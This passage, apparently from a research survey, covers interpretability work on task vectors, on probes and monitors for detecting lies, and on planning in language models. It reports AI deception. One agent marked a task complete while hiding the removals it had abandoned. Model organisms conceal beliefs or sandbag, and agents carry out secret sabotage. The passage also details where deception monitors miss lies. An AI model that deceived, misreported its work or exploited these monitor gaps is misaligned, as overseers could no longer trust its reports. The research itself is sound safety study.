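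Lee and colleagues used contrastive covariances to find where attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B represent an object's order and identity. With nine objects and boxes in each prompt, order took up two or three dimensions of the query-key space, and identity took up nine or ten. They then swapped these parts of the keys between the right box and a randomly chosen wrong one. Swapping either one alone moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping along random directions had almost no effect.

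This account is incomplete. When the researchers split up one head's scores in an example, part of each score came from neither source. The order information also raised the score of a wrong box, which would be easy to miss if one looked only at the final attention weights.

Binding could matter for safety when a prompt contains instructions from several people. If a model tracks who said what partly by order, it might treat a user's request as the developer's. Lee and colleagues didn't test anything like this, but the method would suit it because a researcher could specify the speakers in advance.

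### Task vectors and function vectors

Copying can't fully explain in-context learning. "Yellow" isn't in the prompt about apples and limes, so no head could have copied it. The model must have inferred the task and applied it to corn.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) proposed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that the model compresses the demonstrations $S$ into a single vector $\theta(S)$ and then applies it to the question $x$:

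$$T([S, x]) \approx f(x; \theta(S))$$

Here $T$ is the model's output on the full prompt, and $f$ is what the later layers compute from the question and the vector. To test this, they replaced "Corn" at the end of the prompt with an unrelated word, "Plum", and saved the activation at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and patched the saved activation in at the arrow in the same layer. The vector couldn't contain anything about corn, and the model could no longer see the demonstrations.

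Across 18 simple tasks, models given the vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. Without demonstrations or a vector, they reached only 10–20%. The vector could also override demonstrations in the prompt. When the prompt contained examples of changing verbs to the past tense but the model received the vector for "-ing" forms, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the model performed the vector's task in 77% and 78% of cases.

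Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the task. For each head, they averaged its output over many prompts for one task. Next they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was, and replaced the head's output with the average. The head's score was the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

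$$f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $a$ is the head's output and $\bar{a}$ is the average. They selected the heads with the highest scores across tasks, 10 in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B, and added up those heads' average outputs. They call the sum a function vector.

Adding a function vector to a prompt with no demonstrations raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures are averages over six tasks and count only questions that the model could answer after ten demonstrations. A vector made by averaging the whole residual stream, instead of the outputs of selected attention heads, raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%. Function vectors also worked in ordinary prose. When prompted with 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 1.5% of the time without the function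 vector for opposites and 55.2% of the time with it.

These vectors are stronger evidence than an accurate probe, because inserting one makes the model perform the task. Unlike an account of copying, they also give an auditor a compact representation of the task the model is attempting, which can be compared between prompts. But neither study explains how the model builds the vector from the demonstrations or how later layers use it, as Hendel and colleagues acknowledge. Todd and colleagues found that the attention heads they identified attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations. However, they replaced each head's whole output, so their experiment can't separate the effect of where a head attends from the effect of what it copies.

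It is also unclear how far a function vector represents the task itself. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for seven concepts, such as opposites, from models of up to 72 billion parameters. They used open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same concept, vectors from open-ended questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions.

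They then searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the concept was the same, whatever the format, and added up those heads' outputs to get concept vectors. In every model, at most four of the top 20 heads for concept vectors were also in the top 20 for function vectors. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 70B towards giving the opposite of "salty", a function vector from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but one from multiple-choice questions mostly made the model write an opening bracket. Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whatever format they came from. However, their effects were generally smaller, and they did little in prompts without demonstrations.

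So the heads that represent the task most abstractly are different from the heads that contribute most to performing it. An auditor looking for a harmful task by its function vector might miss the same task in a different format. If the auditor used a concept vector instead, they might detect a representation that has little effect on what the model does next.

### Which heads matter for few-shot accuracy

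By 2023 there were two accounts of in-context learning, one based on induction heads and one on heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score each head for induction, they gave the model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how much the head, at each token in the second copy, attended to the token that had followed it in the first. For function vectors, they used Todd and colleagues' score.

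The top 2% of heads on each score barely overlapped, and in seven of the models they didn't overlap. But function-vector heads in most models ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing induction heads could therefore also remove heads that carry function vectors, and make induction look more important than it is. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and did the reverse when they removed function-vector heads.

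On 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads lowered it substantially. The gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models, although the difference shrank with scale. The two measures largely capture different abilities.

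In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but no function-vector heads became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Suppressing induction heads during training could test this.

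This result shows that the simplest routing mechanism doesn't explain how larger models learn tasks from examples. It doesn't show that content explains more than routing, because function-vector heads also move information between positions, and none of these studies broke down those heads' attention scores into features. Even the narrower conclusion needs some care. Luger and colleagues found that scores based on exact repetition don't track fuzzy induction, so some of the heads that Yin and Steinhardt didn't count as induction heads may have been matching opposites or translations.

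Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters, a grown model that duplicated blocks of its layers during training, and a looped model that ran some of its layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy than induction heads. But removing larger numbers of induction heads reduced accuracy more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the four-layer network it started from. How much a mechanism matters can therefore depend on how developers built the model, even when the training data is the same.

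Scores for individual heads can also hide heads that work against each other. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, for example A if the numbers add up to more than 7. Some of the heads that responded to the labels supported the right answer, and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type.

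In one of these combinations, removing the supporting heads reduced the right label's advantage in log-probability by 0.25, and removing the suppressing heads increased it by 0.29. Removing both groups changed almost nothing, so a researcher who tested them only together would have concluded that they did nothing. However, the models were poor at the task. In this case accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.4%, when guessing would give about 50%. The same suppressing heads helped the model produce correct opposites, so they aren't simply faulty.

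Wang's results also show that knowing where the strongest suppressing head attended is not enough to explain what it did. Shuffling which content each attention weight applied to, while keeping the weights themselves fixed, removed 52–83% of the head's direct negative contribution to the answer.

### Tasks that don't fit in one vector

Most of the tasks so far have one-word answers and could appear in a vocabulary exercise. Single vectors do much worse on harder ones, and there is a theory of why. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector works like one demonstration made by blending the originals. In a simplified transformer without softmax, a model that has seen one demonstration $(x_1, y_1)$ predicts roughly

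$$\hat{y} \propto y_1 (x_1^T x)$$

The bracket is a single number, so every prediction points in the same direction as $y_1$. Such a model can't learn certain tasks that map items in two directions. Dong and colleagues found that task vectors also fail on tasks of this kind in real language models. They also found that inserting several vectors into a prompt with demonstrations improved results on a range of tasks. These results fit the theory but don't prove that real models blend demonstrations in this way. Researchers still disagree about which activations count as task vectors, according to *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026).

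Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) offer a different diagnosis in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*. Demonstrations give a head new content to copy, but they also take attention away from the rest of the prompt. Let $u'$ be what a head would output if it couldn't attend to the demonstrations, $w$ the share of its attention that remains on everything else, and $b$ what it copies from the demonstrations. Its actual output is then

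$$u = w u' + b$$

This holds exactly, because hiding the demonstrations scales up the other attention weights until they sum to 1. If the demonstrations receive 60% of a head's attention, $w$ is 0.4. A function vector captures only something like $b$. Xiong and colleagues recorded $w$ and $b$ for every head, averaged them over a set of questions, and applied the averages to prompts without demonstrations. They call the result a task operator. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-8B, with each method using eight demonstrations.

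| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0% | 49% | 37% | 67% | 69% |
| Upper case | 0% | 95% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing a sequence | 0% | 9% | 21% | 60% | 67% |
| Removing duplicates | 0% | 9% | 57% | 66% | 77% |
| School maths problems | 59% | 74% | 64% | 79% | 91% |

Part of the improvement comes from intervening at more positions. In a smaller Qwen model, limiting the operator to the fixed words of the prompt template didn't affect accuracy at translation, but cut it from 39% to 8% at reversing sequences. For reversal, what the model learned from the demonstrations also affects how it processes the sequence and writes the answer, so a vector taken from one position will miss much of what the model learned.

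The researchers also tested the two parts separately at the template positions. On translation and the other non-reasoning tasks, using only $w$ or only $b$ gave 0% accuracy, even after they refitted the part they kept. On the school maths problems, $w$ alone did as well as both together, perhaps because the model could already solve such problems and mainly needed a shift in attention. This suggests that describing only the content that demonstrations add will often be too narrow, because demonstrations also change how much the model uses everything else.

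A task operator reproduces the effect of demonstrations, but it doesn't identify which features made a head attend to the examples or what the copied content means. QK attribution could identify those features, but Kamath and colleagues applied it to prompts about copying, opposites and multiple-choice answers, none of which required Claude to infer a task from examples. The obvious next experiment is to apply it to function-vector heads while a large model infers a task from examples, and then to do the same for a role that a system prompt assigns. Until someone does, an auditor may be able to extract a vector for the role and make another prompt produce the same behaviour, but will have trouble establishing which words in the system prompt led the model to adopt the role.

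## Deception: what each kind of method has detected and explained

A language model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia may have the fact wrong, in which case its statement is false but honest. If the model represents Canberra as the capital and says Sydney anyway, it is lying. If it says Sydney to achieve a goal, such as pleasing a user who has bet on Sydney, it is engaging in strategic deception.

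Strategic deception doesn't require a false statement. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had to make some additions and removals on Spotify. It made the additions but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task complete and told the user only about the additions.

A probe that detects whether a model represents a statement as false should flag lies but not honest mistakes. But it may also flag a falsehood that the model quotes to correct it, and it will probably miss a misleading omission.

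### Why a model's beliefs are hard to verify

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they know to be lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, so researchers need to know what the model believes. If a developer fine-tunes a model to say that the sky is green, the model may be lying, it may have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may have learned a reflex that involves no belief, and its output is the same in each case.

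Asking a model whether it has a hidden behaviour doesn't settle the question. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama-3.3-70B, which many researchers use to build model organisms, about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it. Its answers were false confessions 17.5–20% of the time.

Building test cases for lie detection is also circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test cases in which some method already exposes the lie, and real lies may be harder to detect.

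Cooney and colleagues got around part of this problem by training 13 model organisms that mention their hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One believes that its user is female. It uses feminine forms when translating a sentence about the user into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. On new questions where gender mattered only implicitly, the gender models built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the belief 78% of the time. The researchers also surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found little evidence that those models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about, which makes earlier results on them, good and bad, hard to interpret.

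*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contextual falsehoods, which contradict something in the transcript, from introspective falsehoods, which one can recognise only by knowing what the model believes. If a tool reports an error and the agent tells the user that everything worked, that is a contextual falsehood, which any careful reader of the transcript can catch. A model's false denial of a hidden goal is introspective, because the same words could be honest from another model. Access to a model's internals can help most with introspective falsehoods, but reliable labels are also hardest to get for them.

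### Probes on prompted and trained lies

The usual baseline is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that wasn't in their training data. They also reportedly detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate.

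Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% only by copying what looks like an error in the released code. The probe's score for a response is an average over its tokens, but the code set the alarm threshold from individual token scores. With the threshold set on whole responses, the probe caught 73.2% on the same data. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC figures, which don't depend on a threshold.

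Cooney and colleagues then compared four detectors, including a version of this probe and a new one called Did-You-Lie. The new probe reads the activation at the token where the model answers yes or no to the question "did you lie in the last message?". Another detector uses the model's outputs rather than its activations, specifically the probabilities of its answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions that follow the possible lie. The table shows median results on prompted lies and on lies that the researchers trained into the model organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

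| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 linear probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The 2025 probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer three times out of four. Its balanced accuracy is close to chance because a threshold set on ordinary chat data is wrong for these models. Some of the failure is therefore a calibration problem, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would perform poorly even at the best threshold.

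When the researchers used a prompt, rather than training, to make a model hide its belief about the user's gender, the 2025 probe and the unrelated questions still did little better than guessing, so training isn't the only cause of their poor results. Did-You-Lie reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop. The fourth detector, a language model that reads the subject model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. That score is inflated because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

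Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results a few months later. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of which contained falsehoods, mostly contextual ones. They tried probe designs that combine activations from many layers and tokens, and tested them on eight model organisms that deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. They compared each model's false denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it didn't have.

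The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately does badly at maths. The probe may not have failed on that last model. Cooney and colleagues had found that the maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, but Hollinsworth and colleagues present evidence that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has this goal when asked about it. When the context included an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Without independent evidence of what the model believes, it is hard to tell whether the probe missed a lie or the model's denial wasn't one.

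The researchers kept only lies that the model's written reasoning revealed and honest denials where the reasoning revealed no lie, which makes for a cleaner test than an auditor would face. More importantly, a simpler method did equally well. It asks the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compares the probability the model gives to an admission with the probability it gives to a denial. Its median AUROC on the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. So for these lies, the probes extracted little that wasn't already visible in the model's output probabilities.

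Probes had a clearer advantage in catching sabotage. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents a normal task plus a secret side task, and scored each step after asking whether the agent had done anything the user didn't request. In one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of a large Qwen model's sabotage steps than the text monitor did. The researchers set each threshold on the test data, so a deployed monitor would probably do somewhat worse.

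### What a monitor would catch

Zhang and colleagues show that a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs when few false alarms are allowed. They gave nine models everyday tasks with some pressure to mislead the user, such as an order from an apparent authority or a corrupted file. The share of runs judged deceptive ranged from none for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then fed transcripts of Gemini agents to a smaller open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of honest turns, and 18.9% at 1%.

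An agent's run averages 16 turns in this study, and each turn can trigger a false alarm. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and make a false claim in 1 in 1,000 of them. That gives 100 deceptive runs and 99,900 honest ones, which contain about 1.6 million turns. The last column of the table assumes that false alarms occur independently.

| False alarms allowed per turn | Deceptive runs caught, out of 100 | Honest turns flagged | Honest runs flagged at least once |
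|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 16,000 | 14,800 |
| 2% | 57 | 32,000 | 27,600 |
| 5% | 100 | 80,000 | 55,900 |

At the 2% setting, only about 1 flagged run in 485 would be deceptive. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower the numbers in the last column, but those numbers would have to fall enormously before people could check every alert. The company could instead send flagged runs to a more expensive monitor. That monitor would have to examine about 28% of the company's traffic, and 43 of the 100 deceptive runs would never reach it.

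The figures depend heavily on whether single responses or whole runs are scored, and on how common deception is. If the corrected 2025 probe scored 100,000 single responses, 100 of them deceptive, it would catch 73 and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly 1 alert in 15 would be correct. If a quarter of the agents' runs were deceptive, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro under pressure, about 41% of the runs flagged at the 2% setting would be deceptive.

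The catch rates come from only 37 deceptive runs. The probe caught all of them at the 5% setting, but that is compatible with a true rate as low as about 92%. The probe also uses another model's activations as that model processes the transcript, so it can detect only deception that the transcript reveals, not anything Gemini represented but didn't write down.

Probes look more useful when someone asks a few pointed questions. One of the models in *Telling FIBS* secretly steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and the probe caught 94% of its false denials with a 2% false-alarm rate. An auditor who asked this model about 100 possible goals, including the real one, could expect about two false alarms and would probably catch the lie. But the auditor would have to think of the real goal and ask about it as an enterprise customer. When the system prompt described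 the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials, perhaps because the model doesn't represent itself as having the goal in that context.

### Why probes fail on new kinds of lie

The training data may not determine what a probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, for example 1. The model should say 1 if an ally asks for the bit and 0 if a rival asks. If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so the probe could be tracking either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

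With rivals, the two are always opposite. If the probe tracks the prescribed answer, it will rank the rival conversations backwards when scored as a truth probe. For any probe trained on allies alone,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

on the rival conversations. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it deceived rivals every time. At the last layer, the truth probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

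A better-trained probe could easily read the truth, but an auditor who saw the score of 0.006 might conclude that the model had learned to hide it. Although that score is highly informative, because reversing it would give 0.994, the auditor wouldn't know to reverse it without labelled examples of deception.

The probe trained on both kinds also had about twice as many examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating truth from the prescribed answer. The prompt states the bit explicitly, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the failures other researchers have reported.

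Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, measured the direction separating true from false statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel when they first appeared, rotated apart from the middle layers on, and were almost opposite by the later layers. A truth probe trained on honest answers at a late layer would therefore tend to rank lies backwards. This could produce the kind of reversal Jayabahu found, and it fits the finding that the ally-trained probe had worked perfectly at some earlier layers in the models where it reversed.

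Probes can also rely on details specific to their training examples. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios, again in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested it on other kinds of deception. It had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports that cover up insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then split the training activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Probes trained on the new scenarios using only these components scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so these components contained the relevant information.

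A search that used labels from the new scenarios found that a probe trained on role-play needed only 8 to 15 components to transfer well. Most of these were not components the original probe relied on. The components it relied on most seemed to encode surface features of the role-play scenarios, while the ones that transferred encoded the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly.

To try to find the right components without labels from the new setting, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from the examples that activated it most and least, and rate how well it should generalise. Training on the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUROC a lot on the insider-trading reports, to 0.881, but only a little on underperformance, to 0.662.

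In both explanations, the training data lets a probe succeed in too many ways. More varied data should help, and the results in *Telling FIBS* suggest it does. But nobody can collect examples of every reason a future model might have for lying.

### Attention heads involved in lying

Routing studies of lying began by looking for the attention heads responsible. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) traced instructed lying in Llama-2-70B to 46 heads in five layers. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Switching off one head at a time in two middle layers showed that only a few of the 64 heads mattered for lying. A greedy search then selected a set of heads to disable. According to Pandey, disabling 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced lying to the rate of ordinary hallucination.

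Yang and colleagues link such heads to the rotation of the truth direction. They averaged head activations over runs in which the model was told to lie, then inserted these averages into honest runs. Doing this for a handful of middle-layer heads shifted the model towards lying and rotated the truth direction, whereas doing it for the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the lie and the rotation share a cause, not that the rotation produces the lie. They also found the same rotation when the model described a scene from another person's viewpoint, which involves no dishonesty, so the heads may belong to a general mechanism for changing an answer to suit an instruction.

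Sycophancy has received more detailed study. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, eight of the ten heads most important for carrying a user's stated opinion on multiple-choice questions were also in the top ten on open-ended ones. But when the user asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer and promoted a new one. An auditor who monitored only the opinion heads would miss this form of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) combines the two kinds of method, using probes to choose 32 heads in Gemma-3 and then examining where they attend. These heads attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue, while heads with low probe accuracy spread their attention more evenly.

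A list of heads can also be a poor guide to behaviour. Pandey found that sycophantic agreement fell from 39% to 3.5% when Meta updated Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B. Before the update, 57 of the 72 heads most important for sycophancy were also among the 72 most important for judging facts, and afterwards 51 were. The overlap barely changed despite the large change in behaviour, much as Pandey's probe results had barely changed after anti-sycophancy training.

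This is a small body of evidence. Most of the models have fewer than 20 billion parameters, researchers asked for most of the lies, and the answers are often a single word. The experiments mainly identify which attention heads matter and don't break down their attention scores to explain why they attend where they do. The Anthropic study of harmful intent discussed earlier comes closest to explaining this, but Claude's answers there looked more like guesses than lies.

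### Reasoning backwards from a hint

Models can also mislead people about how they reached an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but attribution analysis showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

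This is the best example of what routing methods can add here. A probe might have detected that something was wrong with the reasoning, but the attribution showed which part of the prompt had produced the false step. A single example doesn't establish how often models do this, and this one isn't clearly a lie, since the model may not represent its written steps as false.

Content methods can detect the influence of hints on a larger scale. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) pairs each multiple-choice question with versions that hint at each possible answer, so that researchers can compare a model's answers and activations with and without the hint. In a similar design, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that sometimes made it switch. In Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, their best probe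 was almost perfect at detecting whether an answer went against the model's earlier one, even with the written reasoning removed. A simple comparison of output probabilities was almost perfect too, but neither method shows how the hint took effect.

### Attention and activations compared

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) compared attention and activations on the same deception. They also elicited it without asking for lies, by putting four reasoning models in situations where deceiving would help them, such as selling a used car with hidden defects or bluffing at cards. They labelled the results using facts the simulation recorded.

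They wanted to find when a model commits itself to deceiving. After a given sentence $k$ of the model's reasoning, they had it continue 50 times and counted how often it ended up deceiving. If $p_k$ is that share, the change due to the sentence is

$$\Delta_k = p_k - p_{k-1}$$

A sentence counted as a commitment to deceive if it came with a rise of more than 0.3. Between 16% and 58% of deceptive runs contained such a sentence, depending on the model, and it usually came after the midpoint.

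They then trained classifiers to recognise these sentences in four situations and tested them on a fifth. The table gives the AUROC for each model.

| What the classifier used | GPT-OSS-20B | R1-Distill Llama-8B | R1-Distill Qwen-7B | R1-Distill Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the latest sentence | 0.482 | 0.491 | 0.544 | 0.542 |
| Activations | 0.645 | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.653 |
| Attention patterns | 0.673 | 0.641 | 0.729 | 0.707 |
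| Attention and compressed activations | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.728 |

Attention patterns did better than activations on three of the four models, but the differences are small and the setup gave attention an advantage. The attention classifier used summaries from every layer, while the activation classifier used only the last layer, which is often not the best place to read a concept. Combining the two gave the best result on three models and nearly the best on the fourth, so each seems to contain information the other lacks. None of the scores is high enough for a practical monitor.

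The most useful attention features measured how much the model attended to its current sentence rather than earlier text, and how abruptly this changed. They show where the model attended but not what caused it to, so they are much weaker evidence about routing than QK attribution.

Merrill and Srivastava also looked for heads that contribute to the deception. They selected between 0.8% and 8.3% of each model's heads using only the card game. Replacing those heads' activations with ones from an honest continuation made the deceptive sentence 31–77% less likely in the other four situations. Steering the same heads briefly in one model reduced its deception rate from 63% to 52%. Heads selected for bluffing also affected deception in car sales, which is the best evidence so far of a shared mechanism for unprompted deception. However, actions were labeled deceptive if they were misleading, whether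 or not the model intended to mislead. In one situation, a guide who recommends anything but the shortest route through a maze counts as deceptive, even if it made a mistake.

### Can routing tell a lie from a mention of a falsehood?

A probe for falsehood could react whenever a model represents something as false, including when it writes fiction, quotes someone or corrects an error. Supporters of routing methods can argue that only a lie involves a flow of information in which the model has the truth available but something else in the context, such as an instruction or an incentive, causes it to say the opposite. Tracing that flow ought to distinguish lies from these other cases.

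The closest evidence counts against a simple version of this claim. In the twelve models that Pandey studied, 40–87% of the top heads for judging facts were also top heads for sycophancy. In seven of these models, 25–74% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for instructed lying. In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, the effects of individual connections between heads were almost perfectly correlated across the three tasks. Judging facts, sycophancy and instructed lying therefore use much of the same circuitry, so an auditor couldn't conclude that a model was lying from seeing these heads active. The discordance heads in Claude have the same limitation, since they respond to a mismatch regardless of what the model then does with it.

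Pandey's results don't rule out a more careful version of the claim, because Pandey didn't separate the query, key and value inputs of each head. The same heads could be attending for different reasons when a model lies and when it judges a statement. QK attribution might reveal an incentive on the query side when the model lies and a request for a verdict when it judges a statement, but none of these studies tests that.

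Content methods may also be able to learn the distinction. Many training examples in *Telling FIBS* contain a deceptive answer followed by an honest admission, and the label depends only on the last reply. A probe that reacted to any falsehood in the conversation would misclassify these examples. The examples don't cover quotation or fiction, but researchers could add both.

A fair experiment would use the same false sentence in several contexts. The sentence could be "The brakes were replaced last year", in a simulation where the model has notes showing that they weren't. In one version, the model is selling the car and says this to a buyer. In another, it quotes the sentence to correct it, and in a third, it writes the sentence as a line in a story. In a fourth, the notes wrongly list the brakes as replaced, so the model makes an honest mistake. Researchers would use a neutral conversation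 to check what the model takes to be true.

They would then train a probe and a detector based on QK attribution on the same examples, and test both alongside a text monitor on new motives for lying and new kinds of mention. The training examples must include mentions, or the probe could fail for the reason Jayabahu describes. If routing captures what makes something a lie, the QK detector should lose less accuracy than the probe on the new cases.

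Researchers could test the mechanism more directly by taking the attention weights of the important heads from a run in which the seller is honest and inserting only those weights into the other runs, as Sun and colleagues did for persuasion. The lying seller should then admit that the brakes are old, while the quotation and the story should stay the same. If the story changed too, the heads would be handling falsehoods in general. If the probe did as well as the routing detector on new cases, there would be little reason to trace attention just to detect lies, though tracing might still be needed to find out what caused a lie.

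## Goal-directed behaviour: what each kind of method has found

A model that deceives strategically does so to achieve a goal, so an auditor who catches it will want to know what the goal is and what else the model might do to reach it. A goal here is a representation of a future outcome that shapes what the model does now.

A model can represent an outcome without planning for it. Claude has features for rabbits that are active when it reads about rabbits and usually have nothing to do with what it is trying to write. Planning also requires the model to choose earlier steps because they lead to the outcome. Pursuing a goal across contexts further requires that the outcome keep shaping the model's choices when the situation changes or the usual route is blocked. Safety researchers worry most about pursuit across contexts, but nearly all the evidence from language models concerns planning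 within a single short text.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later than the next token. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write words that lead up to it. Predicting later tokens with a probe does not establish either condition. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its future tokens without any need for a plan. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin". But it would have written "is" next anyway, so the representation did not shape the words in between. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts planning with improvisation, in which a model writing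 verse picks each word as it comes and looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

### The rabbit couplet

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They built an attribution graph backwards from "rabbit" and found that many of the important features were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. They had expected to find improvisation instead. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These fed into features at the end of the second line that made Claude say "rabbit".

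The researchers then suppressed both candidates and strengthened a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the last word only if they did it at the line break. They also built a graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line, and found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the plan had shaped the wording as well as the rhyme. When they injected words in a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either Claude doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacked features for some of the words.

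Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) used the same couplet in the NLA experiment described earlier, in which editing "rabbit" to "mouse" redirected Claude Opus 4.6's rhyme about half the time. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" stopped appearing, but some completions became incoherent, including one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

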